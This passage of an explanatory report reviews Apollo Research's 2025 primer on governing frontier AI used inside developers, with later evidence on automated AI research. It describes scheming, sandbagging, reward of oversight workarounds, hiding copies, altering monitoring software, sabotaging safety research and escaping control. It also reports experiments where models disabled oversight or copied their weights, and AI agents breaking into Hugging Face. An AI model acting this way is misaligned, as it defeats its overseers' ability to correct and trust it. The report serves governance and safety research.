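# Apollo Research's 2025 recommendations for governing the internal deployment of frontier AI

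## What the report is and what it means by internal deployment

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often use a new model internally before any customer can use it. The public usually learns about a model on or around the day of its release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) asked what a company should do before release: which tests to run before employees start using a model, who may use it and for what, who decides, and whom the company should tell. The paper's subtitle is "a Primer on The Governance of Internal Deployment", so this report calls it "the primer".

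Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, published the primer in April 2025. Eight of its nine authors worked at Apollo, and the ninth, Girish Sastry, was independent. The lead author, Charlotte Stix, is Apollo's chief governance officer, and her co-author Marius Hobbhahn is its chief executive and co-founder. The team wrote for decision-makers in AI companies, government and society at large, but addressed the recommendations to the companies. Apollo described the primer as the first of its kind in a summary dated 17 April, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), though Stix and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion by METR, another testing organization, to test models early enough to catch misbehavior during internal use.

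Apollo Research announced its founding on 29 May 2023 in the first post on *Our blog*. An early job advertisement described the organization as London-based and concerned above all with models that appear to share their developers' goals in order to pursue different ones. Part of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose *Apollo Research general support* announced a grant of $2,178,700 on top of support from June 2023. According to *About Apollo*, the organization tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024 and ran tests for all the major AI companies in 2025. In January 2026 it left its fiscal sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Apollo Research (2026) gave growing market demand for its tests as part of the reason, and set up a product team to build monitoring tools for AI agents.

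The measures in the primer include tests for scheming and monitoring of internal AI use, and Apollo now sells or supplies both. This is a weak reason to distrust the recommendations, because the monitoring business came after the primer and people who test for deception are likely to worry about it anyway. Still, anyone using the primer as a standard has good reason to want someone else's view of how well such tests work.

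### What counts as internal deployment

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Consider a coding model that only a company's staff can use. During training, the model is still changing and nobody relies on its code. During testing, testers score the code it writes for trial problems and then discard it. Internal deployment begins when engineers can use the model to fix bugs in software that the company actually runs. External deployment, or release, begins when customers or the public get access. Meta deployed a tool called TestGen-LLM internally, using it on the code of Instagram and Facebook without offering it to anyone else.

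The report defines internal deployment by availability, so a company that gives fifty engineers access to a model has deployed it internally even if none of them has used it yet. The company must therefore complete any steps it plans to take before internal deployment by the time it grants access.

The definition also covers systems, which for Stix and colleagues include the model, its prompts and the databases it can search. This matters because companies experiment with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, including harmful ones that the public version refuses. On a literal reading, a helpful-only version that only staff can use remains an internal deployment even after the company releases the public version. Stix and colleagues do not say this explicitly, but their discussion of helpful-only models supports this reading.

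The boundaries of the definition are less clear. Stix and colleagues expect the users of an internal system to be the whole company, selected teams, a few leaders, or other AI systems. But their examples of selected groups include government partners, artists in early-access programs and outside testers, none of whom belong to the developing organization. They also list learning about a model's new capabilities as one purpose of internal access, which is hard to distinguish from testing. They come closest to drawing a line in an appendix on the European Union's AI Act, where they argue that a system is in use if it creates value for the company by helping to develop its successors, and that only the research and testing before that point counts as development. This leaves a good deal of room for argument when a firm's main business is AI research. A company following the primer would do well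 to write down its own dividing line, such as the first time anyone's real work depends on the model's output.

### Terms that the recommendations depend on

Stix and colleagues define *scheming* as AI systems "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", meaning goals that the developers did not intend. It worries them more than other hazards because a scheming model could deliberately do badly on a test of, say, weapons knowledge, and the company would then choose its safeguards based on a false result. By April 2025, researchers had seen clumsy versions of this in controlled experiments.

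A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Stix and colleagues call it a Frontier Safety Policy. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

Within such a policy, a *tripwire* is a condition set in advance, such as a test result, that requires the company to apply a specified safeguard. If a model meets no such condition, the company does not have to add any safeguards, which is why Stix and colleagues call their scheme flexible and non-invasive. The company still has to run the tests, because it needs them to find out whether a model has met a condition.

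A *system card* describes a system's capabilities, test results and safeguards, and developers usually publish one at release. OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 Sol is an example. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo contributed an assessment of strategic deception, scheming and sabotage to the card, comparing the model with earlier ones.

A *safety case* goes further than a system card by making a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophe in a given setting. A safety case for a model that answers customers' questions would therefore not cover the same model if it had permission to change the company's own code.

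### What the authors left out

Stix and colleagues cover only "highly advanced" systems with broad capabilities. They exclude small and specialized tools as mostly harmless, with a few exceptions such as models that a company uses to monitor other models. They don't define "highly advanced" by a test score or an amount of computing power, so a company has to decide for itself when the recommendations start to apply, and outsiders have to judge whether that decision was reasonable.

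Apollo Research considers only two threats: loss of control over a scheming AI system that does AI research, and a small group's use of internal AI to gather power unnoticed. It does not analyze theft of a model by a foreign state or misuse by a rogue employee, although it expects some of the same safeguards to help with those threats.

The recommendations are for companies to adopt and are not draft law. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU and found that "deploy" could often be read to cover a developer's own use, but they say they are not urging anyone to read the laws that way. They attribute the focus on companies to the project's limited scope and leave open whether governments should step in later.

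The last and most serious limit is that Stix and colleagues had very little information about what companies do internally, as they admit repeatedly. They knew from OpenAI that GPT-4 had been available inside the company for six months before release, and from a journalist's interview that Anthropic had a model comparable to ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. They found no public evidence about what permissions internal systems hold, or either way on whether companies relax safeguards for staff. They inferred that internal models are lightly guarded from companies' incentives, because safeguards can make a model less useful and there are no customers to complain when one is missing. The inference is plausible, but they had no direct evidence for it in April 2025.

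### The five recommendations

Stix and colleagues present the recommendations as layers, each with holes that the others may cover:

1. Extend the safety framework to internal models, so that tests for scheming, and for whether the company could control a model that schemed, come before internal use and determine the safeguards.
2. Write an internal usage policy, a document stating which staff and AI systems may use an internal model, for what, and under which conditions.
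3. Adopt an oversight framework, a document on how the company supervises and enforces the other two, and create an Internal Deployment Team to test models and apply restrictions and an independent Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to decide whether and how staff may use them.
4. Share information about internal models' capabilities, test results and safeguards with chosen recipients, mainly the staff who have access and relevant government agencies.
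5. Draw up emergency plans with governments for threats that get past all of the above.

Each of the five layers is meant to be useful on its own, and the benefit grows as a company adds more. The primer sets no minimum, so it does not establish whether a company that has adopted two of them has done enough.

Several of these ideas come from other dangerous industries. In the United States, a manufacturer that wants to test-market a new chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency the maximum number of people who will receive it. Stix and colleagues modeled the usage policy on limits of this kind. They modeled the fifth recommendation on the incident response plans required of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. In both cases an agency can also refuse permission, but Stix and colleagues did not adopt a permit requirement.

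Three of the measures affect what people outside the development team learn. Extending the safety framework produces test results and safeguards for a model that the public has never seen. The usage policy is mainly a set of rules for staff, and others see it only if the company discloses it, which Stix and colleagues propose under the fourth recommendation. That recommendation also covers information for governments. Where internal deployment has become a matter of national security, they want an agency to receive at least the system cards, usage policies, test results, safeguards, oversight framework and emergency plans.

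Stix and colleagues propose targeted transparency, in which a company shares safety information with chosen recipients instead of publishing it. They would tell the public little, partly to avoid intensifying a race between companies. The public might learn which tripwires a company has set, who sits on its board and how oversight is supposed to work. Outsiders could therefore check that these arrangements exist, but would have almost no way to check what they do.

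### Is governance absent, and is transparency voluntary?

Stix and colleagues are inconsistent about how much governance of internal deployment exists. In the summary they write that it "appears absent", and in the conclusion they drop the qualifier and say there is none. Yet in a footnote they cite company policies that partly cover it. Anthropic's policy already aimed at safe use by its own employees and listed autonomous AI research among the capabilities that could trigger safeguards. OpenAI's framework already applied to significant agents deployed only internally. The evidence supports the narrower claim that some companies had made partial written commitments and that outsiders could not see how they carried them out. That claim is also more useful to a company starting to govern internal deployment now, because it implies that the first step is to audit existing policies.

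The recommendations also conflict on whether the measures would be binding. The measures are described throughout as "company-led", and a company that ignored them would break no rule. In the conclusion, however, Stix and colleagues write of "mandating selective transparency", a phrase Apollo Research repeated in its summary, without saying who would impose the mandate. The most charitable reading is that the company would bind itself, since they want the oversight framework to direct the board to share information. The company could repeal that internal duty. But they also raise the possibility of a board made up of government officials, and of agencies with the power to veto certain decisions, and it is difficult to see either as purely voluntary. To win companies over, they suggest offering benefits such as access to energy or help with security in return for openness, though it is unclear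 whether these would be enough.

### Apollo's later work on the subject

Internal deployment remained one of Apollo's main governance topics. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* lists a memorandum that argues the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment and discusses possible exceptions and objections. It also lists a TIME op-ed, written with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that is largely about transparency. The team also wrote *The Loss of Control Playbook*, which sorts cases by severity into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. According to its *Apollo Update May 2026*, Apollo had contributed a chapter to a Cambridge legal commentary on the AI Act, and Stix had led the loss of control chapter of the International AI Safety Report 2026. Apollo also announced that it would open a Washington office that June.

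Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development*, published in June 2026, expands on the threat sketched in the primer. The map describes ways a capable, scheming system could escape human control while doing AI research, covering only steps that the system carries out itself. Apollo does not assume that the system performs every step perfectly or undetected.

Later work makes the primer's first recommendation look harder to carry out than it did in 2025. In a May 2026 post, Apollo Research (2026) argued that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which undermines the tests as evidence, and that more capable models will probably hide this recognition better. In its update that month, Apollo Research also ranked scheming tests as its second research priority, behind studying how scheming arises, reasoning that nobody can predict the next generation's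 behavior from tests of today's models. A company that follows the primer's advice to run scheming tests before internal use should therefore not treat a clean result as proof that a model does not scheme.

Apollo has responded by asking for earlier testing and for evaluators to work more closely with developers. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Hobbhahn said in July in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The primer had raised the possibility of outside experts flying in to run tests on site under a confidentiality agreement. In late September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, Apollo called for evaluators to be embedded in the developer, with the same access as its employees.

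## Does internal use pose risks that release does not?

If misuse by customers were the only danger a model posed, its developer could safely wait until shortly before release to test it. To justify separate rules for internal deployment, Stix and colleagues therefore have to show that harm can occur earlier, or in ways that a test at release would miss. They do so for several risks, and the evidence has improved since April 2025. Their case for the scenario about political power is much weaker, because nobody has a good way to estimate how likely it is.

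### The premises

Stix and colleagues spread the argument over three chapters. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Internal systems may have weaker safeguards than released ones.
2. They may have wider affordances, meaning the resources and permissions through which a system can affect the world, such as computing power or write access to code.
3. Some people, and some AI systems, have privileged access to them.
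4. Companies use them for work that customers have no chance to attempt, above all automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train or improve other AI systems.
5. People outside the company can see none of this.
6. So a dangerous system could do harm before release, and the harm could grow for some time before anyone able to stop it found out.

Stix and colleagues call the first two premises speculative because they could not observe any company's internal practices. They are almost as tentative about the third, and list the groups that might get access but do not know which ones do. They had some evidence for the fourth, such as Google's use of AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code in 2024.

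Helpful-only models, which don't refuse harmful requests, are the clearest case of weaker safeguards. Researchers have good reasons to want them. For example, they can't test whether a model is able to plan a cyberattack if it refuses to try. Kwon and Casper wrote in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that leading companies often use helpful-only models for research. Six months later, Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reported that OpenAI had been testing a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails when its models broke into Hugging Face. So there is now evidence for the first premise in research and testing.

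It is less clear that companies switch off safeguards for the agents their staff use every day. In September 2026, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported Anthropic's statement that an automated monitor checks every action of its internal agents before the action takes effect. In August the monitor blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week after the fact, and people look at about 50 of them. These are Anthropic's own figures, and a low blocking rate could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things.

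Anthropic has also supplied evidence about an affordance that its model, Claude, has internally but customers' copies lack, the ability to work on Anthropic's own training jobs. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of these jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting after another on the running jobs and found the faulty debugging flag in about two hours.

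Privileged access includes the power to change how a system behaves. Many AI systems have a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every request. Stix and colleagues point out that an employee who could edit this prompt could instruct the system to serve the employee's own interests. They cite reports that the system prompt of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at one point included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Grok 3 was a public product and the instruction became news, but a similar instruction in an internal system might not be reported.

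After a release, outsiders can learn about a model from independent sources: users' complaints, researchers' tests and journalists' reporting. Kwon and Casper observe that internal use produces no such signals, so regulators know only what a company tells them. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, says that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy voluntary disclosure.

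A more accurate fifth premise is that outsiders see what the company lets them see, rather than "none of this." For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by its models and an internal team's draft critique of that report, and let it interview key employees.

### METR's argument about possession and theft

In January 2025, three months before Apollo's paper came out, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made a shorter argument that is in one respect stronger. It starts with ordinary product safety. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before sale because the main danger is to the buyer. A powerful AI model can also endanger people who never use it, even while its developer is keeping it secret.

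METR named three ways a model could cause harm before its release. Someone could steal it, or employees could misuse it for ideological or practical reasons. AI agents could also pursue unintended goals, even during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying themselves out of the company's control. A test that a company runs just before release cannot prevent earlier misuse or sabotage.

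The point about theft depends on almost none of Apollo's premises, because thieves can copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) whatever permissions the company gave the model and whether or not staff use it. As METR noted, a company can end the risks of internal use by stopping internal use, but a trained model remains worth stealing for as long as the company stores it. The company therefore needs adequate security before it trains the model, since the model could be stolen even before a test that precedes internal deployment. Stix and colleagues left theft out of their analysis, so a company that worked only from their two scenarios could underestimate the risk.

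METR considered testing before release probably necessary but certainly not sufficient. It also asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast a model's capabilities before training it.

Theft and misuse by staff are also risks with released models, since a company stores and uses the models it sells. The effect of internal use on later models is more distinctive, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists it among the reasons to treat internal use as a separate risk, alongside high autonomy and access to sensitive systems. If a flawed model helps build the next one, customers may eventually receive a product with faults that began in work no outsider saw. The first of Apollo's two scenarios develops this possibility.

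### Loss of control through AI research

The scenario begins with a misaligned system. Stix and colleagues write that misalignment can arise when developers reward the wrong behavior by mistake, or when a system that behaves well in training behaves differently in conditions that training did not cover. They add, more speculatively, that a system might behave well in training only to please the people who rate it.

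They also rely on the idea of instrumental convergence, according to which very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. A mountaineer and a novelist both need money and uninterrupted time. Likewise, a system with almost any ambitious goal could benefit from more computing power and from nobody switching it off. The rest of the scenario then runs as follows:

1. A company gives a capable system the broad task of improving AI research. The system does well, for example by cutting the cost of training to a third.
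2. The company responds with more resources, larger projects and less supervision.
3. The system meets obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal checks and people who try to change its objective. It gets more done when it works around them.
4. Each success rewards the workaround as well as the research. In time the system seeks resources and avoids oversight as a matter of habit, and it hides this from its developers.
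5. It uses its position to entrench itself. It might conceal copies of itself, take over administrator rights in data centers, alter the monitoring software or sabotage safety research that could expose it.
6. By the time anyone notices, copies of the system are at work throughout the company and its partners, and the developers may be unable to regain control.

The argument depends most on step 4, which requires the company to keep training the system on the results of its own work without noticing how the system got them. A system whose weights stayed fixed could still dodge a particular review, but it would not acquire a lasting drive in this way. Apollo also assumes that, without a research breakthrough, some of the systems that companies use for research will scheme. That is reasonable for planning, but it doesn't follow that any of them will be competent and consistent enough to get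 through steps 5 and 6.

Transformer describes a less dramatic scenario that needs fewer steps, in which a model fudges some numbers, buries an inconvenient result or steers researchers toward a dead end. It might do so merely because it is trying too hard to complete its instructions. Small distortions like these are difficult to catch in research because nobody knows the right answer in advance. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a method for simulating how models might behave when they do safety research inside a company. The concern is that misbehavior there could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. Even this smaller scenario justifies checks before internal use.

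The risks of internal use grow when a company replaces its AI systems quickly. A company that automates research has a reason to replace its AI researcher as soon as a better one exists, and Stix and colleagues expect this to leave too little time to examine each system before it starts work on its successor.

### What the efficiency calculation implies

Stix and colleagues illustrate how fast research might go with a rough calculation about algorithmic efficiency. They start from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that efficiency improves threefold each year, which means developers can match a model's performance a year later with a third of the computing power. They then suppose that AI assistance raises the yearly factor from 3 to 9.

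If E₀ is efficiency at the start and k is the yearly factor, efficiency after t years is

E(t) = E₀ × kᵗ

Efficiency triples in a year at the old pace and grows ninefold in a year at the new one. Since 9 is 3 squared, a year's progress at the old pace takes six months at the new one.

The arithmetic is right, but the description is misleading. "AI Behind Closed Doors" says that the AI system "triples the rate of progress", but raising the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 9 only doubles the speed. Efficiency gains multiply, so two years at the old pace give 3 × 3 = 9, and a company that reaches 9 in one year has done two years' work. In general, the ratio of speeds is the ratio of the logarithms of the yearly factors, which here is log 9 / log 3 = 2. A system that tripled the speed would fit three old years into one and give a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

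| Yearly efficiency factor | Speed relative to the old pace | Time needed for one old year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12 months |
| 9 | 2 | 6 months |
| 27 | 3 | 4 months |

The distinction matters to anyone who wants to compare the example with later measurements, because those usually report speed.

The calculation by Stix and colleagues also doesn't support an *intelligence explosion*, though they mention the possibility. It fixes the yearly factor at 9, so progress is still exponential, only faster. An explosion would require each new system to raise the speed again. Suppose the first year's worth of progress at the old rate took six months, the next three months, the next one and a half, and so on. The total time would never exceed twelve months, so in principle unlimited progress would fit into a single year.

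Whether each round would come faster depends on what else research needs. Anthropic invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit how much faster the whole can go. If AI made half of all research work instantaneous and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. At Anthropic, engineers' review of new code has already become a bottleneck.

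### How much AI research AI already does

Both scenarios depend on automated AI research, the area where the evidence has changed most. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing nearly all of it within a year. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Applied to Anthropic alone, Amodei's prediction was right about the direction but too early if only merged code is counted.

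The amount of code engineers produce is a poor measure of how fast research is moving. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

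Anthropic's models seem to be worse at deciding what to do next in research than at carrying it out. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher was about to go off course and asked its models to suggest a better next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. In 127 other cases where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

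In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It grades research work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and that none of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic derived these shares from its own Slack messages and other internal records.

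The share of tasks that AI automates does not measure how fast research is advancing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that the available data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how much work companies have really automated or what effect this has. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a test of speed. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model crosses the threshold if capabilities are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Automation, as opposed to extra computing power, must also be a plausible cause. In early November 2026 Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, so it had not yet declared a sustained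 doubling.

METR went further the same week. Its staff had spent months investigating the question with deep access to the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), reports METR's central finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and has not seen the unredacted report.

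If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic is making a year's progress in six months, the pace that Stix and colleagues imagined in their calculation. A year's progress would take about nine months at the low end of METR's range and four at the high end. The comparison is loose, because METR assessed general capability and the calculation concerns algorithmic efficiency. It is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence allowed more than one interpretation, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

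An observation by Mowshowitz supports the primer's worry about hidden progress. According to him, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump at Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when one includes the unreleased models that Anthropic was using internally.

Faster research would be less worrying if safety work kept up. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For the research that AI carried out, the share was about 12%. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because it counted work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally. Without earlier figures, nobody can tell whether the share is rising.

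### Concentration of power that nobody notices

The second scenario doesn't require a misaligned system. In Stix and colleagues' account, a company's automated AI researchers improve its software so quickly that it pulls far ahead of everyone else. Because the company uses computers it already owns, outsiders watching for new data centers or large chip purchases see nothing unusual. It then has a workforce that it can copy at will and that never stops working, which lets it outcompete ordinary firms in almost any business. Regulators are too slow to respond, and unions have little leverage because the company needs so few human workers.

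The scenario could then develop in two ways. In the first, governments come to depend on the company's systems for intelligence analysis or military planning, and political influence shifts toward whoever controls those systems without anyone planning it. In the second, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the newest system and begin to use it for their own purposes. A conventional coup needs many people, any of whom may refuse or expose the plot, but here the AI system does their work. The group might hack automated military systems, develop weapons in secret, or build hidden loyalties into AI systems that the government uses.

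The point about accomplices is the best part of this argument, because people who refuse orders are a check on the abuse of power, and AI that can replace them weakens that check. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) also lists concentration of power within AI companies as a concern about internal use.

The other steps in the argument are much less secure. The company would have to keep its secret while growing rich enough to dominate whole industries, and customers and competitors would surely notice that growth. It would also have to turn its lead in research into control of factories, armies or voters. Anthropic has argued that even an AI able to improve itself would not immediately change how industry produces things or how societies organize themselves, and that it could not make an election happen sooner. The point is sound, although an AI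 company has an interest in reassuring people about this. Stix and colleagues do not estimate the probability of any of these steps.

### Have companies kept their best models to themselves?

Power would be easier to accumulate in secret if companies stopped releasing their strongest models, and Stix and colleagues thought this might happen. A company could gain more from using an automated researcher itself than from selling access to it, and selling access would also help its competitors. They saw early signs of this in OpenAI's Voice Engine, which OpenAI finished in late 2022 and made available in early 2024, and in the start-up Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a superintelligent system. However, they also wrote that OpenAI held Voice Engine back out of caution.

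Events since then have mostly contradicted the forecast. Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 5.5, among other models, and OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 Sol commercially. Presumably the companies need the revenue to pay for the enormous amounts of computing power their research requires. OpenAI temporarily withdrew an unreleased model from its own staff in 2026 because the model had misbehaved. The forecast could still come true, because it was about systems more capable than those of 2025.

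Companies have been more inclined to withhold information about their models than the models themselves. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is the competitive motive Stix and colleagues described, applied to information about models that are still on sale.

Apollo's main argument still holds although the forecast failed, because it requires only a period in which the company has a model and the public does not. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) puts this period at weeks or months. If research is moving twice as fast as before, each month also brings twice as much progress.

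### Objections

The primer seems to have attracted little published criticism, so the objections here are mainly to the general argument rather than taken from critics of the primer. Later papers on internal deployment mostly build on the primer, and Kwon and Casper define the term in nearly the same words. This shows the primer's influence but doesn't independently confirm its claims.

Ordinary misuse is likely to be less common inside a company than after release, because employees are few, known to the company and easy to hold responsible, whereas a released model may have millions of anonymous users. These differences don't prevent theft by outsiders or misuse by the people in charge. The users inside a company also include AI agents, and even careful vetting of engineers reveals little about the agents that work for them. In August 2026, according to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing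 research and engineering at any one time on the platform that Anthropic uses most.

Internal use helps a company find faults before customers do, and a rule that prevented it would make released models worse. Transformer compares normal product testing to employees driving souped-up trucks in a closed arena, where only the drivers can get hurt. That comparison fails once a model can reach the internet, as the break-in at Hugging Face demonstrated. Everyday work also differs from a contained trial. Stix and colleagues worry that companies will discover dangerous abilities only after staff have come to rely on a model. The value of finding faults early is therefore a reason to allow internal use in stages, starting with the most contained uses, but not a reason to skip tests before the later ones.

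Critics are largely right that the power scenario is conjecture. Its defenders can answer that evidence might arrive too late because the scenario involves secrecy, and CSET does consider extreme intelligence explosions difficult to detect or rule out in advance. But the same argument would support almost any frightening story about a closed organization. It justifies asking for better information but doesn't show that a coup is more likely.

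The case for testing a model before staff use it, and for limiting what it can access, rests on the risks of sabotage, theft and misuse. It does not depend on the power scenario, which matters mainly for measures that constrain a company's own leaders, such as a board they cannot overrule. Those measures also have a more ordinary justification, because executives racing competitors have an obvious reason to approve a model too soon.

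## Extending safety frameworks to models used only inside the company

By April 2025, many leading developers had safety frameworks with tripwires and matching safeguards, which they used mainly to classify models they were about to release. Stix and colleagues want companies to apply this existing procedure earlier, before any staff rely on a model for work.

Committing in advance is an older idea than the primer. In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described companies setting risk thresholds beforehand, committing to specific safeguards at each one, and preparing to pause development or deployment if the safeguards were not ready. A company can only pause development in time if it tests during development, so this practice already implied some checks before release.

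### The procedure in order

For an internal model, the primer's first recommendation comes to four steps:

1. The company writes tripwires for internal use into its safety framework and states which safeguard it will apply at each one.
2. It tests the model before giving staff access.
3. If the model meets a tripwire, the company applies the safeguard it promised.
4. If the safeguards don't reduce the risk enough, the company does not deploy the model internally.

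A company should write its tripwires before it sees the test results, because otherwise it can choose ones that the model won't trigger. Decisions about who may use the model, and for what, come after the tests and belong in the internal usage policy.

Stix and colleagues admit that the tests are imperfect, but the only alternative they see is to find out when something goes wrong. They don't propose a test score that should count as a tripwire, leaving companies to set their own, and they leave it to future research to settle how much security each tripwire should require. A company could therefore fully follow all four steps with a tripwire that no model will ever meet, so the tripwires are the first thing to check when judging whether a company has carried out the recommendation.

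### Why tests for scheming come first

A scheming model could *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly, on any test of dangerous capabilities. Stix and colleagues therefore treat scheming as a risk that underlies all the others, and they want qualified experts to test for it before internal use even if the company tests for little else.

In experiments by April 2025, models had slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable their oversight mechanisms, and tried to copy what they believed were their own weights to an outside server. The situations were contrived, so the experiments are better evidence of what models can do than of how often they would do it in actual use.

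The primer recommends control evaluations as well as scheming evaluations. A scheming evaluation looks for signs that a model pursues hidden goals. A control evaluation assumes that it might, and measures whether the company's safeguards would stop it. Testers act as the attacker, or have a model do so, and count how often the safeguards catch the attempt. Stix and colleagues are not quite consistent about when companies need this. They recommend control evaluations before internal deployment, but later say that testing safeguards against a scheming model that has gone undetected will "likely" become necessary. A company would do better to start now, because a control evaluation is still useful when the scheming evaluation has given the wrong answer.

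OpenAI has since described in more detail what a scheming research model could do. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the November 2026 system card for those two models, in which OpenAI considers a model that alters test code or results, generates unsuitable training data, or misleads researchers about experiments. This work could look ordinary and do no immediate harm, but if it got past automated checks and human reviewers, it would weaken the safety measures for later models.

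### What else the primer asks for

Stix and colleagues want outside experts to help test the model, because employees have an interest in the result. The company would let the experts read the model's *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes out before answering), train it further, and run it with the software that lets it use tools. It would also give them enough time, which a company could easily overlook when 400 people are waiting for access.

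OpenAI began something similar in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo's access includes some unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine four claims:

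- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests do not bring subversion out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

This is close in substance to what the primer recommends, but it is a four-month study rather than a test that every new model must pass before staff can use it. The assessors also have less access than employees do. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

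The primer also suggests limiting the percentage of critical code that an internal model may write on its own, and requiring strict review and approval before anyone uses that code. The percentage limit is the weaker safeguard, because a few lines in the right place could disable a monitor. A model that writes 5% of the critical code could do as much harm as one that writes 50%. It makes more sense to specify which code is critical, such as the programs that train, test and monitor models, and to require human approval for every change to it. This will take time, since review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic.

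Stix and colleagues want baseline security that prevents outsiders from stealing the weights, the model from copying itself out of the company's systems, and any employee from running a large fine-tuning job unmonitored. (Fine-tuning is further training, and it can remove a model's safeguards.) By the time an internal model can replace a top AI researcher, they want security of at least SL4, the second-highest of five levels defined by the research organization RAND. The company needs this protection before testing begins because of the risk of theft.

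The newest proposal is "coup evaluations", which would measure whether a model could help a small group seize power and whether it would. Stix and colleagues present this as an idea for further research, and it looks hard to carry out. The relevant abilities are mostly ordinary ones, such as planning, persuasion and hacking, and companies already test for some of them. Whether a model would help is harder to measure, because that depends on what the plotters tell it. A helpful-only version would comply by design, and the people in the primer's scenario are the most likely to have access to it. A good result for the standard model would therefore be weak evidence about the danger the test is meant to assess. Limits on who can use or create a helpful-only version seem more useful.

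### One tripwire applied to model M

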